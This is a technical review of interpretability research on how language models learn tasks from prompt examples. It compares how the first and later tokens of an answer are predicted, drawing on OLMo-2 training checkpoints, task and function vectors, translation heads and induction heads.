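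They also checked which formula the trained models used by feeding them random numbers that followed no rule and solving for the coefficients that best reproduced the outputs. One model with an early shortcut used the original formula for the earliest predictions and switched to the shortcut once it had enough numbers. A model trained on the same kind of rule, but with the heavier weight on the first prediction, used the original formula throughout. So a transformer can use different formulas for early and later predictions in one sequence, and the training loss can determine whether it does.

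This is good evidence that an easy rule for later positions can interfere with learning a general one. But the task involves no recall, and the rule is the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. Removing the easy rule also doesn't guarantee that the model learns the general one. When Chen and colleagues mixed two untagged three-number rules, models reached about 95% accuracy if at least one rule had a shortcut available after one prediction, though they failed on the first prediction. When both shortcuts became available only later, none of the tested models generalised.

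### Reweighting the loss on first tokens

Retraining the toy model with a larger weight on the first state after a repeated label would directly test the gradient explanation. By the calculation above, a weight of 3 would make the first token count as much as all the later ones together in a resumed segment. A weight of 40 would match the experiment on shortcuts.

Giving the first token extra weight in training would probably make first-token recall emerge sooner, but that alone would prove little, because extra weight should speed up almost any skill. A useful control would give the second token the same extra weight instead. The two tokens are equally common, so the comparison would show whether first-token recall is slow to learn even when the first token is weighted more heavily.

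The later tokens would be more informative. If label-based recall forms first, it should already predict them well, leaving little error for observation-based recall to correct. With a swapped label, the retrained model should then recall the wrong system for the second state as well as the first, with an expected error near 2. It should also use the label to break the tie when every system shares the same next state. If the model learned to predict the first token early in training but still didn't use the label for the second, the order of learning couldn't explain why the label doesn't affect later predictions. Each run would take around five days, so researchers could try several weights and random seeds.

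## Translation in OLMo-2 training checkpoints

First-token recall might develop late only in small models trained on vectors. To find out, Daniels and colleagues looked for the same order of learning in OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They tested each checkpoint on translation prompts much like the one about rain in Lima.

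They took 100 English sentences from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and used Google Translate to produce Spanish versions. (The original BIG-bench task asks for phonetic spelling instead of Spanish, but the OLMo-2 tokenizer can't handle some of the phonetic symbols.) Each prompt has two finished translations and a third sentence for the model to translate. Here is one prompt with the three sets of labels that they tried:

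| Arbitrary labels | Unseen final label | Meaningful labels | Text after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: | X: | Spanish: | Inició el ascenso del Imperio Británico en la India. |
| Y: | Y: | English: | It started the rise of the British Empire in India. |
| X: | X: | Spanish: | Hicieron acusaciones sobre la plataforma. |
| Y: | Y: | English: | They made accusations about the platform. |
| X: | X: | Spanish: | Che fue otro dictador que ascendió al poder mediante un levantamiento militar. |
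| Y: | Z: | English: | (the model continues from here) |

The correct answer begins "Che was another dictator". The results are presumably for Spanish to English translation. Daniels and colleagues describe the task as English to Spanish, but their printed prompts all go from Spanish to English, and they mention scoring answers against an English translation.

They scored the first and second tokens of the answer separately, and supplied the correct first token when they tested the second.

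### The jump at 50,000 steps

With the arbitrary labels, first-token accuracy rises abruptly around 50,000 training steps. Second-token accuracy is higher and improves more gradually. With the meaningful labels, first-token accuracy is much higher and the accuracy gap between the two tokens disappears.

The jump comes early in training. Step 50,000 is about 5% of the way through pretraining, since *How2Everything* (2026), which tests language models on how-to instructions, lists 928,646 as the same model's last pretraining step. By that step, the model has trained on roughly 210 billion tokens, based on the 42 billion that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports for step 10,000.

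Daniels and colleagues conclude that before the jump, the model could already begin a translation but couldn't infer from the examples that it should. The comparison between labels supports this fairly well, because both versions of a prompt contain the same sentences and have the same correct first word. If a checkpoint produces that word after "English:" but not after "Y:", a lack of Spanish knowledge can't explain the failure.

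The comparison also controls for an ambiguity in Spanish, which often omits the subject of a sentence. "Inició" can mean "he started", "she started" or "it started", so even a good translator might not begin with "It". This should lower first-token accuracy with both sets of labels, so it can't explain a difference between them.

The jump may look more sudden than it is, because accuracy, unlike the squared error in the toy task, doesn't measure partial progress. For example, if the probability of the correct first token rises slowly from 10% to 50% while that of its strongest competitor falls from 40% to 20%, the score for that sentence still goes from 0 to 1 at a single checkpoint, when the correct token becomes the most likely. If this happens for many sentences at about the same time, the average jumps. A plot of the correct token's log-probability would show whether the underlying change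 is also abrupt.

The choice of measure can greatly change the results for this model. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested OLMo-2 7B on a different in-context task. At the last checkpoint of the main training stage, the model ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts but wrote it on only 17%.

With 100 sentences per point, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. That is precise enough to establish a large jump or gap, but a difference of five points could easily go unnoticed. So "the gap disappears" only means that any remaining gap is too small to detect with this sample.

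### Does the second token need the examples?

In the toy task, good second-token predictions require some form of recall, because the matrix exists only in the context.

OLMo-2 learned Spanish in training, so given the Spanish sentence "Hicieron acusaciones sobre la plataforma" and the first word of its translation, "They", it could predict "made" without the label or the two examples. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the translation task is a case of *task recognition*, where the examples only identify a task that the model learned in training.

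The missing control is a prompt without examples. Three versions would be enough:

- The first English token alone. This measures how predictable English sentences are after one word.
- The Spanish sentence and then the first English token, with no examples and no labels.
- The full prompt, as in the original test.

If the second and third versions gave the same accuracy, the second-token curve would measure how well each checkpoint translates rather than how well it learns from the prompt. The gradual rise would then be unsurprising, since translation presumably improves gradually during training. Daniels and colleagues don't report this control.

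The closest experiment used another model, Llama-2 7B. In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the base model with a copy they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Both had to translate from English, given an instruction but no examples. The base model often failed to start translating and kept writing English instead. Only 31.8% of the instructions the researchers tried got it to translate at all.

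Zhan and colleagues then added the first token of the fine-tuned model's translation to the prompt, and the base and fine-tuned models largely agreed on the next token. When their top choices differed, the fine-tuned model's choice was still among the base model's 20 most probable tokens 90.8% of the time. With one or two such tokens added, the base model translated about as well as the fine-tuned one. The tokens could also come from a small translation model or a dictionary.

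Without any examples in the prompt, a model can therefore be poor at starting a translation but good at continuing one. This is consistent with Daniels and colleagues' view that the start is the difficult part. But it also suggests that OLMo-2 could get a high second-token score without learning anything from the prompt's examples. The experiment only partly provides the missing control, because its instruction names the task and the target language.

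Some of the second-token score may not depend on translation, since a verb is likely after "They" whether or not there is a Spanish sentence. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the attention heads that most influence correct translation also strongly affect whether a model writes grammatically in a single language.

### A sentence that begins the same way in both languages

The sentence about Che is a better test than most. Both the Spanish and the English begin with "Che", so a model that repeats the Spanish gets the first token right (if "Che" is a single token). At the second token, the model has to choose between "fue" and "was", and only the examples and the label favour English, because the supplied "Che" fits both languages.

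This resembles the toy traces in which every system has the same next state, where the toy model couldn't use the label to choose between the systems. If later checkpoints of OLMo-2 wrote "fue" here while getting ordinary first tokens right, that would be strong evidence that OLMo-2 has the same weakness. If they wrote "was", they would be using the label or the examples to predict a second token, which the toy model failed to do.

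Daniels and colleagues don't report results for individual sentences, and 100 sentences may include only a handful that begin with a name. But it would be easy to write a few hundred that do.

### Replacing "Y:" with "Z:"

In another variant, the final label is "Z:", which appears nowhere else in the prompt. Second-token accuracy is about the same as with "Y:", but first-token accuracy varies widely from one checkpoint to the next.

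Daniels and colleagues take the steady second-token accuracy as further evidence that the model doesn't need the label once it has started translating. That's probably true, but the supplied first token is a problem here too. If an English word after a Spanish sentence is enough for the model to continue the translation, any change to the label should have little effect.

They also say the result matches the toy model, but it matches only the earlier checkpoints. After about 30 million training examples, an unseen label did disrupt the toy model's later predictions. There may be no reason to expect this late change in OLMo-2. In ordinary text, unlike in the toy task, a new label can introduce almost anything, so the model has less reason to treat "Z:" as a fresh start when the words after it clearly continue a translation.

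The first-token swings are harder to interpret because, as Daniels and colleagues point out, there is no right answer after "Z:". They still score the output against the English translation. The model could reasonably produce English, because an English sentence has followed each Spanish one so far. It could also produce a third language or a comment, because the label is new. If two of these continuations are almost equally probable, small changes in the weights could change which one is most probable on many sentences at once. Daniels and colleagues consider the swings unexpected and don't explain them.

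The regular alternation of languages also complicates the original test. With "X:" and "Y:", a model could learn that every second line is in English without using the labels. The jump at 50,000 steps would then show that the model had learned to use the examples, but not that it had learned *label-based* recall. Ending the prompt with "X:" where "Y:" belongs would help test this, because a model that relied on the label should begin another Spanish sentence. Daniels and colleagues ran this kind of test on the toy model but don't report one for OLMo-2.

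### Heads for the language and heads for the meaning

Daniels and colleagues didn't search for circuits in OLMo-2, so their results concern only its behaviour and the timing of its abilities. They say the experiment confirms their conjecture about multiple mechanisms, but a gap in accuracy alone can't confirm it, since the second token is also easier to predict.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Translation Heads*. They looked for the attention heads that matter for translating whole sentences, using base models from several families, including Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2, and 20 translation directions, all into or out of English. Their prompts resemble the OLMo-2 prompts, with "Q:" and "A:" as labels, five examples and no instruction.

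They spoiled the examples in two ways. In one set of prompts, the example answers were correct translations into the wrong languages, so the prompt no longer indicated the target language. In the other, they were random sentences in the right language, so the prompt no longer indicated that an answer should mean the same as its question. The researchers then ran the model on a spoiled prompt $\tilde{c}$, replaced one head's output with its average output $\bar{a}$ on intact prompts, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token *y* rose:

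$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{c},\ a \leftarrow \bar{a}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c})$$

A head with a large $\Delta$ carries some of the information that the spoiled examples lack. Fewer than 1% of heads had a markedly larger effect than the rest. The heads for the target language were mostly different from those for the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each had a Jaccard index (intersection over union) of 0.13, so about 23% of the heads in each list were also in the other, compared with 5% for two random lists.

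In translation, then, different heads handle language and meaning, rather than first and later tokens. Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the important heads depend on the position of the predicted token by repeating the search at the first token of the answer, after two correct tokens, at a random position, and at whichever position the spoiled examples changed the prediction most. For English to French in Gemma-3-4B, the top heads were similar in all four searches, for both language and meaning.

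This is evidence against a language model using one set of heads to start a translation and another to continue it. If the first token had its own heads for reading the task from the examples, a search two tokens later should have found different ones. The result also suggests that the examples still influence later tokens to some extent.

But the method detects only heads whose output depends on whether the examples are intact. Heads that continue a translation from the source sentence and the English words so far, without using the examples, would behave almost identically on intact and spoiled prompts, so their $\Delta$ would be close to zero. The later-token mechanism that Daniels and colleagues propose for OLMo-2 might work this way. The search also covered fully trained models, so it doesn't show which heads were active around step 50,000.

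Lasnier and colleagues steered models during translation by adding the average outputs of the top heads to the residual stream. The position they had used to find those heads made little difference in Gemma-3-12B but mattered more in smaller models.

### Keeping to the language after the first word

Lasnier and colleagues also tested models with their language heads removed, this time using prompts with an explicit instruction. When Gemma-3-12B translated out of English, removing 1% of its heads, chosen for their effect on the language, left it switching between several languages within a sentence. The words it had already written in the target language weren't enough to keep it in that language, which suggests that a model needs its language heads after the first word too.

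This result can be reconciled with the Llama-2 experiment, where one or two tokens were enough to put the base model on course, if the language heads respond to the words already in the answer as well as to the instruction. A French word at the start would then lead to more French through these heads, and a model without them would have to rely on weaker cues. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but a simple test would be to remove the language heads only after the first token.

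When translating into English, however, Gemma-3-12B kept writing English even without the language heads, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large share of English in its training data. Removing the heads for meaning damaged these translations much more. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) similarly reports that English-dominant models working on Chinese text tend to switch back to English after a full sentence. The tendency towards English seems to be stronger at the start of a sentence than in the middle.

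The OLMo-2 prompts ask for English. If English is also the model's default, its early first-token errors might have little to do with the choice of language. For example, a checkpoint could write an English sentence unrelated to the Spanish one, such as another remark about the British Empire. Daniels and colleagues don't report what the wrong tokens were. Sorting them into Spanish words, unrelated English words and near misses such as "He" for "It" would show what the model had yet to learn. Translating the same sentences from English to Spanish would also help, because an English default would then work against the correct answer.

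### Features that start a translation

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for what makes a model begin to translate. They studied Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using *sparse autoencoders*. These auxiliary networks break a model's internal activations into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time.

They first kept the 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts at the end of the source text, the name of the target language or the end of the prompt. They then narrowed these down to 45 whose effects on the model's activations all pointed in nearly the same direction.

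Switching off the features of this kind in layer 25 raised the rate of "hallucinations" in English-to-Chinese translation by 48 percentage points. The term here covers unfaithful translations, output in the wrong language, empty answers and repetitions of the source. Doubling the activation of a single feature in layer 12 lowered the rate from 19% to 10%. It also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese.

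The amplified feature helps by making the model more likely to open its answer with a phrase such as "Translation:" or "Arabic:". In the Arabic translations, the share of answers with such a phrase rose from 46% to 77%. In effect, the model writes its own meaningful label before the translation, which fits the OLMo-2 result that the label "English:" removed the difficulty of the first token.

These features may not be the first-token mechanism that Daniels and colleagues propose. Wu and colleagues changed the features at every step of the answer, so the features may also help to continue a translation. They also chose the features for their activity in the prompt and never searched for a separate set during the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes other features, in a model's last layers, that researchers can change to force an answer into another language.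 Neither finding shows that a model switches mechanisms after the first token.

### Other evidence from training checkpoints

No one seems to have replicated the translation test on another model's checkpoints. But a few studies have followed related abilities through training, and they help narrow down what might have changed at 50,000 steps.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 7B on prompts with recurring labels. Both models could already copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested, after 10,000 steps, which for the 7B model is a fifth of the way to the jump. The model is therefore unlikely to have first learned to match a repeated label at the jump. After learning to copy labels, it probably learned the harder skill of using a label to retrieve a task.

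In the same study, removing the heads that detect repeated tokens had opposite effects on one measure in the early and the fully trained 7B model. So even if someone found separate circuits for the first and second tokens in the finished OLMo-2, those circuits might not be the ones that caused the gap at 50,000 steps. The study also tested six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but that model performed at chance on all of them. Replicating the translation test would require a model that can do the task by the end of its training.

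Learning from examples also keeps improving long after the jump. On the task in *From Copying to Composition*, OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts at the end of the main training stage. This rose to 64% after only 5 billion tokens of a second stage with different data, and to 69% in the finished model.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracks single-word translation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model throughout its training on nine languages. The model first learned to copy tokens, which gives the right answer when a word looks the same in both languages. It later learned to translate words with no tokens in common, and copying errors became less frequent. An early OLMo-2 checkpoint might likewise repeat the Spanish sentence after "Y:". It would get "Che" right and nearly everything else wrong, and its first-token accuracy would rise once it stopped copying. If so,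 the jump would come from a decline in copying, and it would be little evidence about whether the model uses separate mechanisms for the first and second tokens.

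## Task vectors and answers longer than one token

A model predicts the first token of a translation at the last token of the prompt, such as the colon in "Y:". If it has identified the task by then, its activations at that token should contain information about the task. In 2023, two research groups found such information by copying activations from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. Almost all their evidence comes from the first token of the answer.

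### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, wrote prompts with an arrow as the label. Applied to antonyms, their procedure goes like this:

1. Give the model some examples and an unrelated dummy query, such as "happy → sad, wet → dry, tall →".
2. Record the residual stream at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. This is the *task vector*.
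3. Start a new prompt with a query but no examples: "hot →".
4. At the same layer, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector. Let the later layers run as usual.
5. See whether the model's next token is "cold".

The query in the first prompt is "tall", so the vector can't already contain the answer "cold". The second prompt has no examples, so the model can only get the task from the vector.

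The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 13B on four of the 18 tasks:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Spanish to English | 29% | 76% | 88% |
| English to Spanish | 5% | 78% | 82% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |

Across all the tasks and seven models, the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples.

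The researchers also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples. They gave a model examples of the past tense (go → went) and inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, which the model produced 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So when a model predicts from the arrow, it relies mostly on the vector there, even though it can still attend to the examples.

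Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with single-token answers, so their experiments contain no later tokens. They list the lack of longer answers as a limitation.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token. They took prompts with ten examples whose answers had been shuffled, replaced a head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. Lasnier and colleagues later used nearly the same test to find translation heads.

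In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect. At the last token, these heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The *function vector* for a task *t* is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. The researchers added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks without examples, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These are shares of the queries that each model answers correctly when it does have examples.

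The function vector must work by triggering a computation in the model's later layers, because simple addition can't turn each word into its antonym. Suppose that adding $v$ to the vector for "hot" gave "cold", and that adding it to "cold" gave "hot". Adding it twice would then change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero. The need for later layers also explains why the vector has almost no effect when researchers add it near the last layer.

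Some answers in these tests have more than one token, but Todd and colleagues scored only the first. If "Buenos Aires" takes two tokens, "Buenos" alone counts as correct. The accuracies above therefore measure how often the model produces the correct first token when given a function vector.

In one set of tests, the researchers did let the model write several tokens, with the query placed in an ordinary English sentence. After 'The word "link" can be understood as a synonym for', GPT-J with the English–French vector wrote "lien" and then continued in French. But they added the vector at every new token, so we can't tell whether the model needed it after "lien". They could have tested this by no longer adding the vector after "lien".

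The capitals vector had different effects at different positions. The model received the same vector at every token. After "When you think of Netherlands," it wrote "you think of Amsterdam" and went on in ordinary English about other Dutch cities, naming the capital only once in the printed text. This one example suggests that a function vector's effect depends on what the model has already written.

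### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The heads that produce function vectors are natural candidates for the first-token mechanism. So are induction heads, which promote the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

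To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head scores highly if, at each repeated token, it attends to the token that came next the first time. To find function-vector heads, they used the test with shuffled answers. They took the top 2% of heads on each score.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was among both the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But induction and function-vector scores are correlated. In most models, the heads in one group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector activity.

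Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt:

- In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.
- Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two kinds grew with model size.
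- In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Without this control, removing induction heads looked more harmful. Some earlier studies may therefore have credited induction heads with effects that came from function vectors.

In the seven Pythia models, induction heads also emerged earlier in training than function-vector heads, at around step 1,000 of 143,000 compared with around step 16,000. The function-vector heads then grew stronger until the end of training. Many of them had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

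Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads may also perform induction, and their induction scores may fall because their attention serves more purposes. They find this explanation harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. But their own conjecture doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

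The Pythia models' accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise along with the induction heads, long before the function-vector heads appeared, and function-vector scores grew gradually. These are reasons to doubt that the late arrival of function-vector heads is connected to the jump in OLMo-2's first-token accuracy at 50,000 steps, which came well after that model could copy labels. Measuring function-vector scores in OLMo-2 checkpoints from before and after the jump could show whether the two changes coincide.

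These results make function-vector heads the better candidate for starting an answer, at least in larger models. They don't show whether a model still needs those heads for later tokens. Yin and Steinhardt report one accuracy per task and don't explain how they scored answers with several tokens, so we can't tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from errors in the first token or in later ones.

### One vector for a whole answer

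Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on complete answers. They started with Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample inputs and outputs, and kept 3,096 instructions that allow many different inputs. Two large language models then wrote at least 30 input–output pairs for each instruction. The tasks include classifying topics, rewriting sentences and translating documents.

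In each test, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B seven examples and recorded its state at the final arrow. They inserted this state once, at the arrow of a prompt with a new input and no examples, and the model generated an answer. Another language model gave the answer two scores from 0 to 10, one for correctness and one for having the right kind of output, such as a category name in a classification task.

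On 1,000 of the tasks, vectors from layer 15 worked best, but their average score for correctness was still below 3. Scores for giving the right kind of output were higher, so a vector apparently often leads the model to give the right kind of answer without enabling it to find the correct one.

But one vector can be enough for a long answer. Given "The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future", the model with a task vector for French translation wrote "Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique." With examples in the prompt, it wrote the same sentence except that it began with "Le roman", which is closer to the original.

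The later French words have two possible explanations. Once the model has written "Ce", the English sentence and a French word may be enough for it to continue the translation, just as one or two tokens were enough to steer Llama-2's output in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues. Alternatively, the vector may still influence the later words, because the arrow remains in the context and attention heads in the layers above the insertion can read from it at every later token.

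In a more revealing case, the model had to label the parts of speech in "We love to travel in the summer." With examples it began "We (pronoun) love (verb)", but with the task vector it repeated the sentence. Both outputs begin with "We", so a test that scored only the first token would have counted the failure as a success. The mistake came at the next token, where the model wrote "love" instead of opening a bracket. When it had to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", it again copied the list, so its first word was correct because the right answer also begins with "Banana".

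These cases resemble the sentence about Che, which starts with the same word in Spanish and English. "Ce" shows that the answer is in French, but "We" doesn't show that the answer needs parts of speech. If the vector helped only with the first token and the model then relied on what it had written, the French sentence would be expected to work and the other two to fail. But Tikhonov and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate successes and failures, and the vector may never have contained the parts-of-speech task.

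### Different vectors within one answer

To find out why single vectors fail, Tikhonov and colleagues examined answers one token at a time. They gave the model descriptions of cars to convert into short records in JSON, a data format:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

The seven examples show which attributes to extract and in what order. At each position in a new record, the researchers replaced the model's layer-15 state with a state from the record in the last example. They tried the state from every position in that example's record and checked whether the model then predicted the correct next token.

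They print the full results for one pair of cars, a green one in the example and a gray one in the test. After `"color":`, the model wrote "gray" only when it received the state from the same place in the example. States taken after `"city":` and `"model":` didn't work, even though the punctuation token is the same. The state from the arrow, the usual task vector, didn't give the right next token at any position.

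They then repeated the test on 100 pairs and measured the average probability of the correct token. A *subtask vector* here is the state from the matching position in the last example:

| Token to predict | No vector | One task vector at the arrow | Subtask vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
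| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All six tokens come after the opening bracket, so they count as later tokens. The vector at the arrow barely affected any of them, but the subtask vectors helped with all six.

The results for "color", "city" and "model" are weaker evidence than the results for the values, which differ between cars. These names are the same in every record, so the state just before "color" in the example may only contain the prediction "color". If the inserted state only carried over the example's next token, the model would write "green" for a grey car. Instead, inserting the state raises the probability of the right colour from 0.02 to 0.61, so the state must carry something closer to "give this car's colour".

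The column without a vector is also informative. The model can often name the city once "city" is in the record, because the description contains the answer. But nothing in the description or the record so far indicates that "city" should follow the colour. Only the examples do, and without them the probability is 0.00. (The researchers presumably supplied the correct earlier tokens, as in teacher forcing.)

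This complicates a simple division between first and later tokens. In translation, the first word of the answer usually makes the task clear, so the model could produce the rest without the examples. In a structured answer, the model may have to use the examples again at several points.

### Learned vectors and mixtures of examples

Extracted vectors might fail because the recorded state is a poor summary of the task. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a vector with gradient descent to make correct answers more probable. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, learned vectors reached an average accuracy of 83.5% on seven tasks with single-token answers, compared with about 38% for task vectors and 37% for function vectors.

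Inserting the learned vector at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last still gave 78.4% accuracy. A vector at one position can therefore influence a prediction at a later one, which makes it more plausible that the French vector kept working after "Ce". However, the two kinds of extracted vector scored below 3% when inserted at the fourth token, so they may not influence later predictions in the same way.

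Yang and colleagues also tested longer answers. Each question offered a short-sighted option and one with better long-term rewards, and the vector had to make the model favour the short-sighted option. Another language model rated how well each answer did this on a ten-point scale. Learned vectors scored higher on average than extracted vectors, and even higher than examples in the prompt. Each answer got only one rating, so the test can't show which tokens depended on the vector. Learned vectors also don't show what a model does by itself, because training may find a vector the model would never form from examples.

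In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why one vector may be too little. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, a weighted mixture of the examples in the original prompt. Take a simplified transformer with linear attention, which estimates a task by one step of gradient descent. If its only example is the pair $(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{y}')$, its prediction for a new query $\mathbf{x}$ is

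$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} \propto (\mathbf{x}' \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{y}'$$

For every query, this is a multiple of the same vector $\mathbf{y}'$. The researchers designed one-to-one mappings that no predictor of this form can solve, and task vectors failed on them in real language models too. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with examples improved accuracy on a range of tasks.

In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, the vector at each arrow in the prompt is a different mixture of the examples. But each arrow comes before an answer, so these are vectors for starting several answers, not separate vectors for the tokens within one answer like those in the car records.

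### Inserting or removing a vector at one position

None of these studies separates the first token from the later ones in an ordinary answer, such as a translated sentence. The experiment on car records comes closest, because it changes one position at a time, but it covers a single artificial format. It also only adds information to prompts without examples, so it can't show what the model would lose if that information were removed from a prompt with examples.

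A direct test would supply the correct earlier tokens and insert a vector at only one position. Let $\Delta_{jk}$ be the gain in the log-probability of the *k*-th answer token when the vector goes in at the position that predicts the *j*-th:

$$\Delta_{jk} = \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}, \text{vector at } j) - \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}), \qquad j \le k$$

Here *x* is the prompt without examples. For *j* = 1 the vector goes in at the label, and for *j* = 2 at the first answer token. Three values matter most:

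- $\Delta_{11}$ measures how much the vector helps to start the answer.
- $\Delta_{22}$ measures how much it helps with the second token when it goes in only there.
- $\Delta_{12}$ measures how much a vector at the label still helps with the second token.

If the model needs the task only for the first answer token, $\Delta_{11}$ should be large and the other two close to zero. But $\Delta_{22}$ could also be small because the second token was easy to predict anyway. The test therefore needs answers like the one about Che, where the first word doesn't reveal the task. A vector recorded at a label might also be unsuitable for other positions, so researchers should also try vectors recorded after the first answer token in the examples.

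The reverse test would start from a prompt with examples and replace the outputs of the function-vector heads with their averages over other tasks, again at one position at a time. Suppose replacing them at the label ruined the first token, but replacing them at the first answer token left the second intact. If the second token still depended on the examples, the heads would then serve mainly to start the answer. Replacing the outputs at the label could also affect the second token through attention. Researchers could measure that effect separately by restoring the label's original keys and values before the model predicts the second token. Lasnier and colleagues found much the same translation heads at the first token and two tokens later, so removing them at either position may well do harm.

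## Copying a word whole or token by token

In translation, a model has to recognise the task and find the right word. Plain copying is simpler because the answer is already in the prompt, yet Feucht, Todd and colleagues found two sets of attention heads that can produce it (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). *Token induction heads* are the ordinary kind, which copy one token at a time. *Concept induction heads* copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens.

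The name "dual-route" comes from a theory of human reading, in which people recognise familiar words whole and sound out unfamiliar ones piece by piece. People with deep dyslexia, which can follow a stroke, often understand a printed word but say a related one, such as "parrot" for "canary".

### "Cardinals" by both routes

Some tokenizers split "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". Suppose a model has read "I hear the cardinals! I hear the" and is about to write the word again.

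Attention only reaches backwards, so the model's state at the first "card" can't yet contain the word "cardinals". The whole word is available at the next token, "inals", where Feucht and colleagues could read off a meaning related to birds, sports or Catholicism, depending on the earlier text. A head that copies the word's meaning therefore has to attend to "inals", and concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied.

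| Prediction | Token route | Concept route |
|---|---|---|
| "card", from the second "the" | A head attends to the first "card", which also follows "the", and promotes "card" | A head attends to "inals" and copies the meaning of the whole word |
| "inals", from the second "card" | A head attends to "inals", which also follows "card", and promotes "inals" | Later layers can still read the meaning that the head copied to the second "the" |

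At the first prediction, the token route carries information only about "card", while the concept route carries information about both tokens. At the second prediction, the token route can also use the "card" that the model has just written. This is similar to the later predictions in the toy model, which depend on the latest state.

The two routes differ for more steps when a word has more tokens. If a tokenizer splits "northeastern" into four tokens ending in "astern", token heads go through the word one token at a time, whereas a concept head can attend to "astern" from the start.

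### How to score a head

Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, a set of slides by Feucht (2026), the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model on "I hear the cardinals! I hear the" and record one head's output at the last "the".
2. Prepare another prompt that also ends in "I hear the" but has unrelated tokens in place of the cardinals.
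3. Run the model on that prompt, with the recorded output inserted at the last "the".
4. Measure how much more probable "card" becomes as the next token.
5. Add "card" to the prompt and measure how much more probable "inals" becomes after it. The insertion stays at "the".

For the *token copying score*, they used the measurement in step 4, but with random tokens instead of a real word. Random tokens have no joint meaning, so a head can only help by copying them literally. For the *concept copying score*, they used step 5 with real words. In symbols, the scores are

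$$S_{\text{token}} = p(r_1 \mid \tilde{c},\, h) - p(r_1 \mid \tilde{c})$$

$$S_{\text{concept}} = p(c_2 \mid \tilde{c}, c_1,\, h) - p(c_2 \mid \tilde{c}, c_1)$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the unrelated prompt, and *h* means that the head's recorded output is present at the prompt's last token. The first random token is $r_1$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the first two tokens of a real word, such as "card" and "inals".

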